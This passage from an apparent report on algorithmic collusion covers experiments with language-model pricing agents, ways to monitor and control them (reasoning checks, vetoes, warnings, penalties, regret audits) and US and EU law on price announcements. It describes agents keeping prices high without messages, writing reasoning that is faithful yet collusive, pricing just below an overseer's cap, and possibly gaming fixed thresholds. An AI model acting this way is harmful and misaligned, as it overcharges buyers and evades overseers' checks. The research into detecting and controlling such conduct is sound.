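The effect also lasted longer without price information. By the end of training, permanent partners were ahead by 0.52 on the profit index when prices were hidden and by 0.15 when they were visible, and the smaller difference could be due to chance. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, but it is a reason not to assume that less information always means lower prices. The result may be specific to Q-learning, since a prompted language model can reason about a rival from the start.

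In a separate test, two Qwen2.5 models with no additional training earned more with a permanent partner when their prompts omitted the rival's price. Two other families of models showed no such effect. In the Qwen test, an agent could still work out its rival's exact price from its own sales, because demand was predictable. Closing a public board would likewise not fully hide prices in any market where sellers understand demand well enough.

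The study also shows why a deviation test needs a baseline. When agents could see each other's prices, ordinary profit-seeking accounted for a third to a half of what a test without a baseline would have counted as punishment. After correcting for this, the researchers could not tell whether permanent partners punished more than the others.

### One model leads and another undercuts

Competing sellers may also use models from different companies. Lee (2026) put four sellers in the test market in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The agents used the cheapest models from four developers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with little or no reasoning. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 rounds, without messages.

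The last column of the table shows how well buyers did, on a scale where 0 is the monopoly outcome and 1 is the competitive outcome.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Buyers' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
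| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Four Claude agents reached a price index of 0.80, while four human sellers who could not talk reached 0.06 in Fonseca and Normann's experiment. Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Lee found no significant difference overall between mixed and single-model markets, although the market with all four models was the most competitive. Gemini always opened at 3.00, and adding two Gemini agents to a market with DeepSeek kept prices well above those of four DeepSeek agents.

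When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek earned more because it took some of Gemini's customers. Yet when a rival newly undercut a Gemini agent after round 30, the agent lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time. Gemini still earned almost twice the competitive profit, so tolerating the gap may have cost it less than a price war would have.

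These figures come from ordinary play, where most cuts were small and prices had largely settled. A forced 10% cut might have drawn a stronger response. Still, the figures fit a market in which one agent sets a high price and the others stay just below it, with little punishment for price cuts. Hiding prices in such a market would remove the followers' reference point, so a channel can support high prices even if nobody uses it to detect cheating.

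### Harm without collusion

Buyers pay the same price whether or not an agent would punish a rival for cutting it, so one could argue that regulators should look at prices and ignore the agents' strategies. Lee's results support the point about harm to buyers, who were worse off than under a monopoly in the markets with four Gemini or four GPT agents. This was partly because the agents sometimes settled on prices so high that they hurt the sellers too. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, all the sellers kept their prices at 3.00, earned less than half the competitive profit, and described the result in their notes as stable cooperation.

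The cause of high prices still matters for choosing a remedy, because sellers will replace unprofitable software on their own. The four GPT sellers together earned about a fifth less than they would have under competition, while the four Gemini sellers earned about twice the competitive profit on average. Hiding prices could also help sellers whose agents overcharge by mistake, as it probably did in Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5-mini runs.

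An authority trying to identify the cause would need more than price records. Tran and Yu's test requires copying the market, which is easy in a simulation but not on a real shopping site. The authority could run the sellers' agents in a replica of their market, or order temporary price cuts in some markets and compare those markets with similar ones, though the second method would be less precise.

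## Trials of monitoring and oversight

An authority can rarely copy a market or order price cuts, so most oversight will have to rely on records sellers already produce, or on rules that apply while agents set prices. The table compares four things an overseer could watch in a market where agents coordinate only through public prices.

| What the overseer watches | What it can catch | What it misses |
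|---|---|---|
| Messages between sellers | Nothing, because there are none | All coordination through prices |
| Agents' written reasoning | Stated plans to match rivals or avoid a price war | Plans that an agent never writes down, and whether its prices are high |
| Prices and sales | High prices, divided markets, and prices that were poor responses to the market | Why the seller chose those prices |
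| Responses to test price cuts | Punishment of a seller that undercuts | High prices that do not depend on punishment |

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, point to software that screens companies' public statements, rather than private messages, for collusive signals. That could help with earnings calls, but a listings board contains only prices. However, many language-model agents produce another kind of text, the reasoning they write before choosing a price.

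### Reading the agents' reasoning

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, used two measures of how well this reasoning matches what agents do. Researchers call an agent's reasoning faithful if it accurately describes what drives the agent's behavior. Lee and Park ran nine models in the two-seller test market and eight of them in a three-seller version, with each run lasting 300 rounds.

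Structural faithfulness is about whether an agent reacts to the things it writes about. For the three-seller market, Lee and Park drew two maps of who watches whom. One map links seller A to seller B if A's reasoning mentions B's price or strategy in at least 5 of the 300 rounds. The other links two sellers if one's past prices help predict the other's next price. The structural score is the number of links that appear on both maps, divided by the number on either.

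Intent faithfulness is about whether an agent competes when it writes about competing. Software uses wording to classify the agent's reasoning in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral. It then classifies each of the agent's prices as competitive if it is below the rival's last price, cooperative if it is above, and neutral if it is close. The intent gap is 0 if each category is as common in the reasoning as in the prices, and 1 if no category appears in both.

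| Model | Profit index, three sellers | Structural score, three sellers | Intent gap, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Four other open models | −0.55 to −1.57 | 0.33 to 0.44 | 0.33 to 0.46 |

GPT-5 had the highest structural score and the second-highest profit, and the two Claude models had the narrowest intent gaps. If misleading reasoning were a sign of collusion, the most profitable agents should instead have had low structural scores and wide intent gaps. The ranking by profit is uncertain because each model had only six runs and its results varied widely between them.

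An agent can describe its pricing accurately and still keep prices high, because faithfulness only measures whether what an agent writes matches what it does. Suppose one agent watches its rival's price to undercut it, and another watches to match it and avoid a price war. If both accurately write that the rival's price affects their own, an overseer who checks only for accuracy cannot tell which agent is competing.

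Both measures also work badly once prices are high and stable. In one typical run, three Sonnet 4.5 agents settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds. When prices barely move, a rival's past prices predict little, so an agent that would punish any price cut can look as if it ignores its rivals. The intent measure has a similar weakness, since it counts two agents that match each other at 1.90 as neutral. The structural scores also need some caution, because Lee and Park report a score of 0.68 for a GPT-5 run in which all six links match, which should give a score of 1 under their formula.

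Lee and Park conclude that reading an agent's reasoning cannot be the only safeguard against collusion. Their results support this but don't show that the reasoning is useless. Nobody in the experiment read the text and tried to guess which markets had high prices. Such a reader might have done fairly well, because the Claude agents openly stated cooperative aims, while the open models never used cooperative language and most of them earned less than the competitive profit. An overseer could use statements like these to choose which sellers to investigate, then check their prices.

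### Stepping in before a price takes effect

In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three ways an overseer can respond to an agent's price before it takes effect in a two-seller market. The overseer only recorded what the agent did, asked the agent once to revise its price, or vetoed the price.

| Model | Effect on prices | How the agent's notes treated the overseer's price cap |
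|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A veto brought them to the competitive level | As something it had discovered about the market |
| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | A request to revise pushed them past the competitive level | As a target to overshoot |
| GPT-5.4 mini | They stayed above the competitive level under all three methods | As a limit to stay just below |

Anto and Vazquez estimated that a veto lowered their index of supracompetitive pricing by 0.89 and a revision lowered it by 0.46. But the ranking of the methods reversed between models, so an authority that tested a veto on one model could not assume it would work on another. A marketplace whose sellers use several models might need a different method for each, and might have to retest them whenever a seller switched models.

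A veto also requires the overseer to know which prices are too high. If the cap is above the competitive price, an agent that prices just below it will keep overcharging buyers without breaking the rule. A cap that all sellers know about could even serve as a focal point for collusion. If the cap is too low, sellers will look for a way to leave an oversight scheme that costs them money.

The agents in this trial produced three kinds of text: private notes, a public justification for the price, and a structured flag for disclosing their own conduct. The flag was the clearest, but none reliably showed how an agent had interpreted the rule. Recording the text is therefore a weak substitute for checking what happened to the price.

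### Warnings and hidden penalties

A regulator could also try to influence agents through their instructions. Garra tested this with DeepSeek-V3.1, using the profit prompt and the undercutting prompt from Fish and colleagues' experiments. Some agents' prompts included a warning that "this market is monitored by an antitrust regulator" and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. The warning had no consequences in the simulation.

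Other agents received no warning but faced a real penalty, which the simulation subtracted from their profit before showing them the result. The penalty increased with the average price over the last 25 rounds and with the amount the seller had overcharged. In another treatment, Garra added a third seller that charged a random price between 1.43 and 1.52.

| Treatment | Average price (index), profit prompt | Average price (index), undercutting prompt | Runs above the competitive price, profit prompt | Sentences about price wars per run |
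|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 (0.57) | 1.40 (−0.17) | 7 of 7 | 38 |
| Warning | 1.58 (0.24) | 1.45 (−0.04) | 6 of 7 | 36 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 (0.08) | 1.43 (−0.09) | 3 of 7 | 48 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 (−0.37) | 1.29 (−0.57) | 0 of 7 | 11 |

The index in the last row uses lower benchmarks, because a third seller reduces both the competitive and the monopoly price.

With the profit prompt, the warning in Garra's experiment removed more than half of the overcharge, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of seven runs. Garra's exact figures are uncertain because they come from one model and seven runs for each combination of prompt and treatment. Prices fell much further when Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents not to collude. Oversight also reduced collusion in Agrawal and colleagues' double auction, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026),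 a survey of trading agents.

The last column shows why an overseer should not judge a warning by what agents write after it. Garra counted 1,610 sentences about price wars without a regulator and 503 with the warning, and took this as a sign that the warning had made price wars less prominent to the agents. But the first count appears to cover 42 runs and the second 14, so the number per run hardly changed. Under the hidden penalty, agents wrote about price wars more often, although prices fell almost to the competitive level.

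Under Garra's penalty formula, two sellers who always charged the monopoly price would each see a profit of about 17 per round instead of 34, which is less than the 22 they would earn by competing. Moderate collusion would still be more profitable than competing, since two sellers who both charged about 1.65 would each see a profit of about 27 after the penalty. The agents charged less than 1.65, perhaps because nobody had described the penalty to them and they could not work it out. Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had noticed a regulator.

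Such a penalty would be hard to copy in a real market, because the simulation calculates it from the exact competitive and monopoly prices. Idowu and colleagues describe a simpler penalty on Q-learning programs that charged more than the market average. Collusion fell toward zero as the penalty increased. This penalty can be set without estimating costs, and it applies to any seller who tries to lead a price increase. But two sellers who already charge the same high price would pay nothing, since neither is above the average.

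The random third seller had the largest effect, but it is more like subsidised competition than oversight. It took customers from the two agents and pushed their prices below the competitive level.

### Published rules with fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban with rules that a program enforced. Two firms chose how much of each of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it, with each mostly leaving one product to the other. The agents could not message each other, but they saw each other's past output.

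In one condition, the agents' prompts banned collusion and market division, with no enforcement. In another, a program checked the market every round and applied a published list of sanctions. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension of several rounds. It could earn credits toward a lower fine if the market recovered for two rounds. Each round, both firms received a notice about their status and how to improve it.

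The program applied fixed formulas to public market data to find firms that specialised in one product, products that one firm dominated, simultaneous changes in output, and output that stayed unusually similar across firms. These formulas don't depend on messages, so the same approach can work on agents that coordinate only through public information.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in mixed pairs. They rated market division from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

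| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe market division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforced rules lowered the average rating for all six combinations of models. The ban lowered the rating for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Keppo and colleagues' instruction had the opposite effect on the same model, so a ban that works in one market may fail in another.

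The enforced rules follow a simple condition for deterrence:

p × S ≥ the extra profit per round from collusion

Here p is the chance that the program detects the collusion and acts on it, and S is what the sanction then costs the firm. In the test market, each seller earns about 11.5 more per round at the monopoly price than at the competitive price. If the program caught collusion half the time, the sanction would have to cost at least 23 to offset that gain, or about two thirds of a round's profit at the monopoly price. Better detection therefore allows smaller fines, which matters if some of the firms that pay them are innocent.

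These results do not show that buyers paid less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report no prices, and the firms' profits fell partly because they paid 427 fines. The program fined firms for specialisation and concentration, the same two measures the researchers used to rate collusion. A firm could therefore improve its rating by making a little more of its second product, even if total output did not rise. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to satisfy fixed thresholds in this way.

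Real markets would also produce more false alarms. Two firms may cut their output at the same time because demand fell, and a firm may specialise because it makes one product more cheaply. The rating allows for cost differences by comparing each market with its competitive outcome, but an authority would have to estimate that outcome.

### Auditing past prices

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that relies on one seller's records and does not require knowing the competitive price. The audit estimates the seller's regret, which is how much more it could have earned with different prices if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. A competing seller should have little regret once it has had time to learn, while a colluding seller has a lot because it keeps passing up the profit from undercutting its rivals.

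Suppose two sellers in the test market both charge 1.925 and earn 33.7 each per round. Either seller could have earned 41.2 by charging 1.66 while the other stayed at 1.925, so each has a regret of 7.5 per round. If both charge the competitive price of 1.473, neither could have earned more by changing its price alone, so their regret is zero. The audit would fail the first pair and pass the second.

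Hartline and colleagues use a strict version of regret called calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor calculates whether another price would have earned more in those rounds. No-regret programs satisfy a simpler version, which only considers switching to one fixed price for all rounds.

The simpler measure fails in one example, where a seller can tell which buyers place a low value on both products. The seller charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no regret by the simpler measure. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, which the calibrated measure detects.

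The difference matters even when sellers have no such private information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct a market in which one seller manipulates another into high prices while both pass the simpler test. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* gives an example in which sellers who pass the simpler test sustain arbitrarily high prices, although common learning programs reached the competitive price in the paper's simulations. Collina and colleagues note, however, that the market outcome is competitive if every seller has almost no calibrated regret.

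### What the audit needs to see

An auditor needs the seller's prices, its sales in each round, and the probability with which its program chose each price, but not the source code or the rivals' records. The audit is therefore an exception to the view in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that no single firm's records can reveal collusion. A seller can also pass the audit whatever its rivals do.

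The auditor needs the probabilities because nobody observes what a seller would have sold at a price it did not charge. Suppose a program charges 1.66 in 2% of rounds, chosen at random, and sells 62 units each time. The auditor divides 62 by 0.02 and records 3,100 units for each of those rounds and zero for the others. Over many rounds, these records average 62 units, the right estimate of sales per round at 1.66.

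This method only works for prices that the seller sometimes charges, so the 2024 audit requires a program to try every possible price occasionally. Estimates for rarely charged prices are also very noisy. With ten possible prices, each charged at least 1% of the time, and a tolerated regret of 5% of the highest price, the published formula requires nearly 7 billion rounds for 95% confidence. A seller that changed its price every minute would need about 13,000 years. As published, the audit is far from practical for a single product, but the formula covers the worst case, and Hartline and colleagues name a less demanding test as a goal for further work.

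The 2025 version drops the requirement to try every price. For prices the seller never charged, the auditor assumes the highest regret the data allow. This puts the burden of proof on the seller. An agent that has always charged 1.925 has no evidence about what it would have earned at 1.66, so it could fail the audit even if it had good reasons for its price.

Most language-model agents choose a single price and record no probabilities. Hartline and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from how often a seller charged each price over a short period, which works if the seller's pricing changes slowly. The summary agents in Bichler and colleagues' experiments would be easier to audit because they already assign a probability to each price.

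### What the audit catches and what it misses

A regret audit can catch some sellers that Tran and Yu's deviation test would clear. The agents they trained against tit-for-tat never punished a price cut, but each had a regret of at least 8.8 per round because it could have earned more by undercutting the other. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' example, the seller that draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution would also fail the audit, since it could have earned far more by always charging slightly less than its rival.

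*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* notes that the audit would flag programs that only make statistical mistakes as well as those that collude. This may help buyers when the mistakes raise prices. But a seller whose price is too low also has regret, and fining that seller would not protect anyone.

The result also applies only to the period the auditor examined. Hartline and colleagues stress that they measure the regret of one run, not of the program itself. A language-model agent could pass an audit in March and collude in April, after a new rival arrives or the seller changes a sentence in its prompt. Regular audits would help, but each would need enough data of its own.

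The most serious gap is that an auditor who does not know a seller's cost must accept any figure within a plausible range, and a high price looks competitive if the assumed cost is high enough. In the test market, a seller that charges 1.925 against a rival at 1.925 would have no regret if each unit cost it about 1.53 instead of 1. Hartline and colleagues likewise found that Q-learning programs that had reached high prices failed the audit when the allowed range of costs was narrow and close to the truth, but passed when it was wide. An authority would therefore need invoices or other evidence of what the seller pays, which is easier to find for a shop that resells goods than for an airline deciding what one more seat costs.

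## How courts and agencies treat public price announcements

An audit could prove that a seller kept its price above the competitive level without proving that it broke the law, because neither US nor EU competition law forbids high prices as such. When sellers have exchanged no private messages, a case depends on whether something they said or did in public amounts to an agreement, a concerted practice or an attempt to start one.

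### The agreement requirement in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, but an agreement need not be a contract. *Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2021) quotes two of the Supreme Court's definitions, "a meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". US courts have generally read these as requiring some exchange of assurances, though an economist might think they also cover tacit collusion.

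The rule on parallel behavior comes from *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp* (1954), in which the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that it had never held that parallel behavior "conclusively establishes agreement" or is itself an offence. A cinema in suburban Baltimore had accused film distributors of conspiring to reserve new releases for downtown cinemas, but it had no direct evidence of an agreement, and the distributors won.

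A private plaintiff must get past a judge twice before a jury hears the case. The judge first rules on the complaint, before the plaintiff has seen any of the defendants' documents. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007, a complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct alone is not enough. Posner (2015), in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*, says this requirement is meant to spare defendants a costly defence against claims that are likely to fail. At summary judgment, after the parties have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, the judge decides whether a reasonable jury could find an agreement on that evidence.

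Plaintiffs overcome these obstacles with plus factors, meaning evidence beyond parallel prices from which a court may infer an agreement. A common one is conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same. Others include a trade association that passes price information between members, and a sudden switch by every firm to the same pricing structure. Courts have no fixed list of plus factors and no set way to weigh them. Baker writes in *The Petroleum Products Litigation Adds to the Debate and Doubt* that many probable conspiracies escape if courts demand too much evidence, but courts may condemn firms that acted alone if they demand too little.

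### Press releases written for competitors

The most detailed US ruling on published prices concerns petrol on the West Coast around 1970. Oil companies sold to franchised stations at an official wholesale price, less a discount that changed often. Pump prices drifted down for three to eleven weeks, then jumped back when the companies withdrew their discounts. Most of the companies announced these withdrawals in press releases, sometimes in advance. For example, Mobil announced on March 26, 1970 that its discounts would end on March 30.

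Four states sued oil companies, and a trial judge ruled for the companies without a trial. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *In re Coordinated Pretrial Proceedings in Petroleum Products Antitrust Litigation* (1990), but agreed that the price pattern alone would not have justified a trial. One company could have raised its price to see whether others followed and quickly reversed the increase if they did not. If matching a rival's price were enough to send a firm to trial, firms would also be afraid to make ordinary pricing decisions.

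The press releases changed the outcome. Executives testified that they published the increases so that competitors would learn of them quickly and, they hoped, follow. Leading an increase was expensive. In three increases Standard Oil led, its sales fell by an average of more than 19% within a week. ARCO tried to lead one in January 1970 without telling the press. According to an internal memo, the attempt failed because competitors thought ARCO's dealers were merely overcharging. The memo recommended that the next increase be "telegraphed to all news media".

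Buyers had almost no use for the announcements. Drivers cared about the price at the pump, and the franchised stations could not switch suppliers and were notified individually of every change. The Ninth Circuit concluded that a jury could treat the announcements, together with the price pattern, as evidence of an agreement, and that allowing this would deter little legitimate conduct. The companies objected that the information was public anyway. The judges called this argument circular, since the information was public only because the companies had published it.

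The companies' history also counted against them. Some had previously checked prices by telephone or in person. A 1969 Supreme Court decision on price exchanges between competitors led Mobil to replace direct contacts with public postings of its wholesale prices and discounts at all its US bulk plants. A Mobil official testified that the company had not meant to change its business practices.

The ruling established only that a jury should decide whether the companies had colluded. It depended on unusually candid testimony about why the companies published their prices. If a pricing agent posted an announcement, there might be no executive who knows why, although the agent might have mentioned competitors in its notes.

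### Why tacit collusion remains lawful

In the Text Messaging case, the plaintiffs had many plus factors but no communication that amounted to an agreement. Between 2005 and 2008, four US mobile networks raised the price of a single text message from as little as 2 cents to 20 cents in ten steps. Together they had about 90% of the market, their costs were falling, and they met in a trade association. In 2010 an appeals court found the claim of collusion plausible enough for the case to continue, but the plaintiffs lost after three years of gathering evidence.

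The plaintiffs' main exhibit was an email in which a T-Mobile employee called the latest price increase "colusive". Richard Posner, who wrote the court's opinion, thought the employee meant tacit collusion. Posner wrote, "Express collusion violates antitrust law; tacit collusion does not." In an earlier email, the same employee had said that other companies were raising prices but "that doesn't mean we have to follow", which would have been an odd thing to write if the companies had agreed to raise prices together.

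His main reason was practical. If a few sellers have drifted to the monopoly price and matching it is illegal, a court would have to tell each of them what it may charge instead. Judges would end up regulating prices as governments once did for public utilities. A new competitor that charged the going rate would also be breaking the law. The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, whom Posner discusses, argues that the Sherman Act should still cover tacit collusion.

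Hartline and colleagues' regret audit answers part of Posner's objection because it gives sellers a standard to meet without specifying a price. But a court using the audit would still have to estimate the seller's costs, much as a price regulator does.

Posner had once been more sympathetic to the other side. In a 1969 article quoted by Harrington, he compared tacit collusion to a newspaper advertisement offering $10 for the return of a lost dog. Whoever returns the dog accepts the offer without having to say so. In the same way, a seller makes an offer by restricting its output, and its rivals accept by restricting theirs.

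### Facilitating practices that each firm adopts alone

Some practices that help firms coordinate fall between an explicit cartel and pure tacit collusion, and the OECD (2012) notes that their legal treatment is much less settled. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge some of them under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and does not mention agreements.

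The FTC challenged the pricing practices of the four US makers of lead additives for petrol, including Ethyl and DuPont. The two largest gave customers more notice of price increases than their contracts required, and promised each customer the lowest price anyone paid. All four quoted prices that included delivery. An administrative judge found that these practices reduced price competition, and ordered limits on advance notice and on announcing price changes to the press. The FTC (1983) upheld some of the findings.

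An appeals court set aside the FTC's decision in 1984, in a case usually called *Ethyl*. Because each company had adopted the practices independently, without an agreement, the court required evidence that a company had an anticompetitive purpose or no legitimate business reason for its conduct. That standard protects many features of pricing software. A seller that rents a program to match competitors' prices can usually explain that it wants to keep its customers, even if the matching means no seller gains by cutting prices.

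### An invitation on an earnings call

Section 5 has worked better against firms that invite a rival to collude. The clearest public example is Valassis, which printed the coupon booklets in US Sunday newspapers. In 2001 Valassis raised its minimum price from $6.00 to $6.30 per page for a thousand booklets. Its only competitor, News America, did not follow and took some of Valassis's customers. A price war brought prices below $5.00 by 2004.

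That July, the chief executive of Valassis opened an earnings call by announcing a new plan. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006) lists what he told investors, and each item corresponds to something the members of a cartel have to agree on.

| What Valassis announced | What it settled |
|---|---|
| It would stop pursuing a 50% market share and keep its current share, in the mid-40s | How to divide the market |
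| From July 26, it would charge News America's customers at least $6.00 | The price and the starting date |
| It would defend its usual share of any customer the firms both served, but charge $6.00 for extra business | How to treat shared customers |
| It would honor four low bids to News America's customers only until August 1 | Why a few low prices should not count as cheating |
| It would look for "concrete evidence" of News America's response, and resume the price war if News America kept competing for its customers | Monitoring and punishment |

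The FTC had no evidence that News America accepted the offer, so it could not show an agreement and instead charged Valassis with making the offer. It gave three reasons for acting without proof of acceptance: acceptance can be hard to detect, even a rejected offer reveals what the sender wants, and a ban does little harm when the offer has no legitimate purpose.

Valassis could not defend itself by pointing out that the call was public. Analysts had no need for the details about shared customers and outstanding bids, did not report them, and had not received such information from Valassis before. Statements on an earnings call are also not quite what economists call cheap talk, because US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts. The FTC said that the audience may therefore have made the offer more believable.

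Valassis accepted a 20-year order that bars it from inviting or joining collusion but lets it publish anything securities law requires. The order contained no fine, and Valassis did not admit to breaking the law. U-Haul, the largest US company in one-way truck rental, accepted a similar order in 2010 after its chairman described on an earnings call how U-Haul had tried to lead prices upward. If either company's rival had raised prices in response, the company could have earned far more than the order cost it.

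### Harrington's three kinds of announcement

Harrington collected nine such episodes from 2001 to 2016 and sorted them by what a firm announced about its rivals. He has worked as an expert for plaintiffs in two of the disputes, over chicken and pork.

In the first kind, a firm describes how it will respond to a rival. Harrington would call this an invitation to collude if the response depends on something the rival predictably influences and trade would suffer once both firms acted on the announcement. The firm can offer to lead, as Valassis did, or to follow.

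In October 2008, neither AirTran nor Delta, its main competitor in Atlanta, charged for a first checked bag. On a call that month, AirTran's chief executive told investors that the company had the programming ready but preferred "to be a follower". When asked whether AirTran would charge if Delta did, he said it would "strongly consider it". Delta had internally estimated a 50% chance that AirTran would match a fee, and had forecast a $46 million loss. After the call, a Delta executive raised the chance to 90%, which changed the forecast to a small gain. Delta announced a $15 fee two weeks after the call, and AirTran announced the same fee a week later.

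Passengers sued under Section 1 and lost at summary judgment, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018. The courts could not rule out that each airline had decided independently. Harrington disagrees, and the forecasts show that AirTran's remark affected Delta's decision. But the courts were looking for an agreement, and the forecasts do not show that Delta had promised anything in return.

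In the second kind, a firm recommends what its rivals or the whole industry should do. Smithfield, a pork producer, told investors in 2009 that it had cut its own production by 13% and that "somebody else has got to do something". Harrington argues that courts should treat such remarks as if the firm had made them privately. Everyone already knows that a company would like its competitors to produce less, so the remark gives investors new information only if it makes those competitors more likely to do so. The remark is a vague signal, though, because it doesn't specify how much they should cut.

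The third kind, a forecast of what rivals will do, is the hardest to judge because investors have good reason to want one. Harrington suggests checking whether the firm gives an outside cause for higher prices, such as rising costs, and whether a firm would profit from acting on the forecast alone. He knows of no documented case in which a forecast by itself served as an invitation.

He leaves out announcements that concern only a firm's own future prices, though he accepts that they can also harm competition. A pricing agent would probably make this kind of announcement most often, so his analysis applies better to a published pricing rule than to a published price.

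### Concerted practices in the European Union

In 1972 the Court of Justice defined concerted practices, which EU law forbids, as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do, but they may not have direct or indirect contact that reveals their planned conduct or is meant to influence a competitor's. Following a posted price is therefore lawful, as it is in the United States, but European authorities have more room to treat an announcement as this kind of contact.

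In the 1972 case, dye makers had announced price increases in advance, and the Court found that this had let them watch one another's reactions and remove the uncertainty about what each would do.

The Court took a different view in *Wood Pulp* in 1993. Pulp producers announced their prices to customers every quarter, often at nearly the same time and at the same level, and the trade press spread the news. The Commission had treated the announcements as an infringement in themselves and the parallel prices as proof of a concerted practice. The Court rejected the first finding because a producer that announced its price still could not be sure what the others would do. It rejected the second because parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else can plausibly explain them, and experts appointed by the Court found another explanation. Buyers had wanted early notice because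 pulp was a large part of their costs, and the market was so transparent that news of a price reached everyone within days.

European authorities became more willing to challenge public announcements in the 2010s, as Shearman's *Beware of Public Announcements* (2014) and Gabrielsen and Gjendemsjø (2018) observed. The authorities often settled these cases by accepting firms' commitments to change their behavior, without finding that the firms had broken the law.

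In a case involving Dutch mobile networks, a KPN executive told a trade journal in 2009 that the company would raise prices and was content with its market share, but would "make other plans" if that share came under heavy pressure. An internal T-Mobile email called this a dilemma, given T-Mobile's ambition to grow. Harrington points out that a company trying to grow would normally welcome a competitor's price rise. The networks later promised that their senior managers would not speak publicly about future prices until their company had made a final decision and put it in writing.

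In 2016 the European Commission accepted commitments from 14 container shipping lines. The lines had regularly announced price increases a few weeks ahead, giving the amount and date of the increase but not the full price, and the announcements did not bind them. Under the commitments, announcements had to include the main parts of the total price and could come no more than 31 days before the price took effect. A line could not charge more than the price it had announced.

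Customers could make better use of the new announcements, but a line could still announce a high price and then charge less if no one followed, because the announced figure was only a maximum. To make a leader bear the risk of leading, an authority would also have to stop it from charging less than the announced price, which would prevent discounts that customers want.

### When silence counts as taking part

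*Eturas*, also from 2016, concerned a notice visible only to sellers. Lithuanian travel agencies used a shared online booking system. Its administrator sent them a message through the system about capping online discounts at 3%, then changed the software so that larger discounts took extra steps. The Court of Justice held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless they had publicly distanced themselves, reported the matter to the authorities or offered other evidence, such as regularly giving larger discounts. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

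That last point could be easier to settle for a language-model agent, because its operator can log every message that entered its prompt. *Eturas* does not extend this presumption to ordinary posted prices, so a seller that sees a rival's price on a listings board has no duty to object to it.

Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, public disclosure can form part of a concerted practice, and information is genuinely public only if customers and competitors can obtain it equally easily. Data that anyone may collect in theory, but that only sellers can afford to collect and analyse, may therefore not qualify. The US airlines' fare filings were public in a similarly limited sense.

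### The tyre investigation

The Commission is now testing how far earnings calls can serve as evidence. According to Goodwin (2025), it suspects Michelin and other tyre makers of coordinating the wholesale prices of replacement tyres, partly by signalling their pricing intentions to one another on these calls. It raided the manufacturers in January 2024 and later a consultancy (Clifford Chance, *Assessing EU antitrust risk in public communications and earnings calls*, 2025).

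The case began with a computer search of hundreds of thousands of earnings calls from many industries. Freshfields' *No safe harbour* describes how the Commission looked for pairs of words linked to pricing intentions or competitors, such as "price discipline", which tyre makers used unusually often. Such a search takes much less work than a study like Aryal and colleagues', but it finds only executives who use the expected words.

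Michelin challenged the raid, and in July 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that statements on earnings calls can be "sufficiently serious indicia" to justify an inspection, according to Ashurst's *General Court*. The Court considered the timing of executives' statements as well as their content. Cartel Damage Claims' *Fear of talking?* (2025) reports that some statements discouraging price cuts came while raw material costs were falling, and that the Court thought these could plausibly be signals. This resembles Harrington's test for forecasts, since falling costs give no outside reason for prices to stay high. Michelin said it had been describing inflation and its position as a premium brand.

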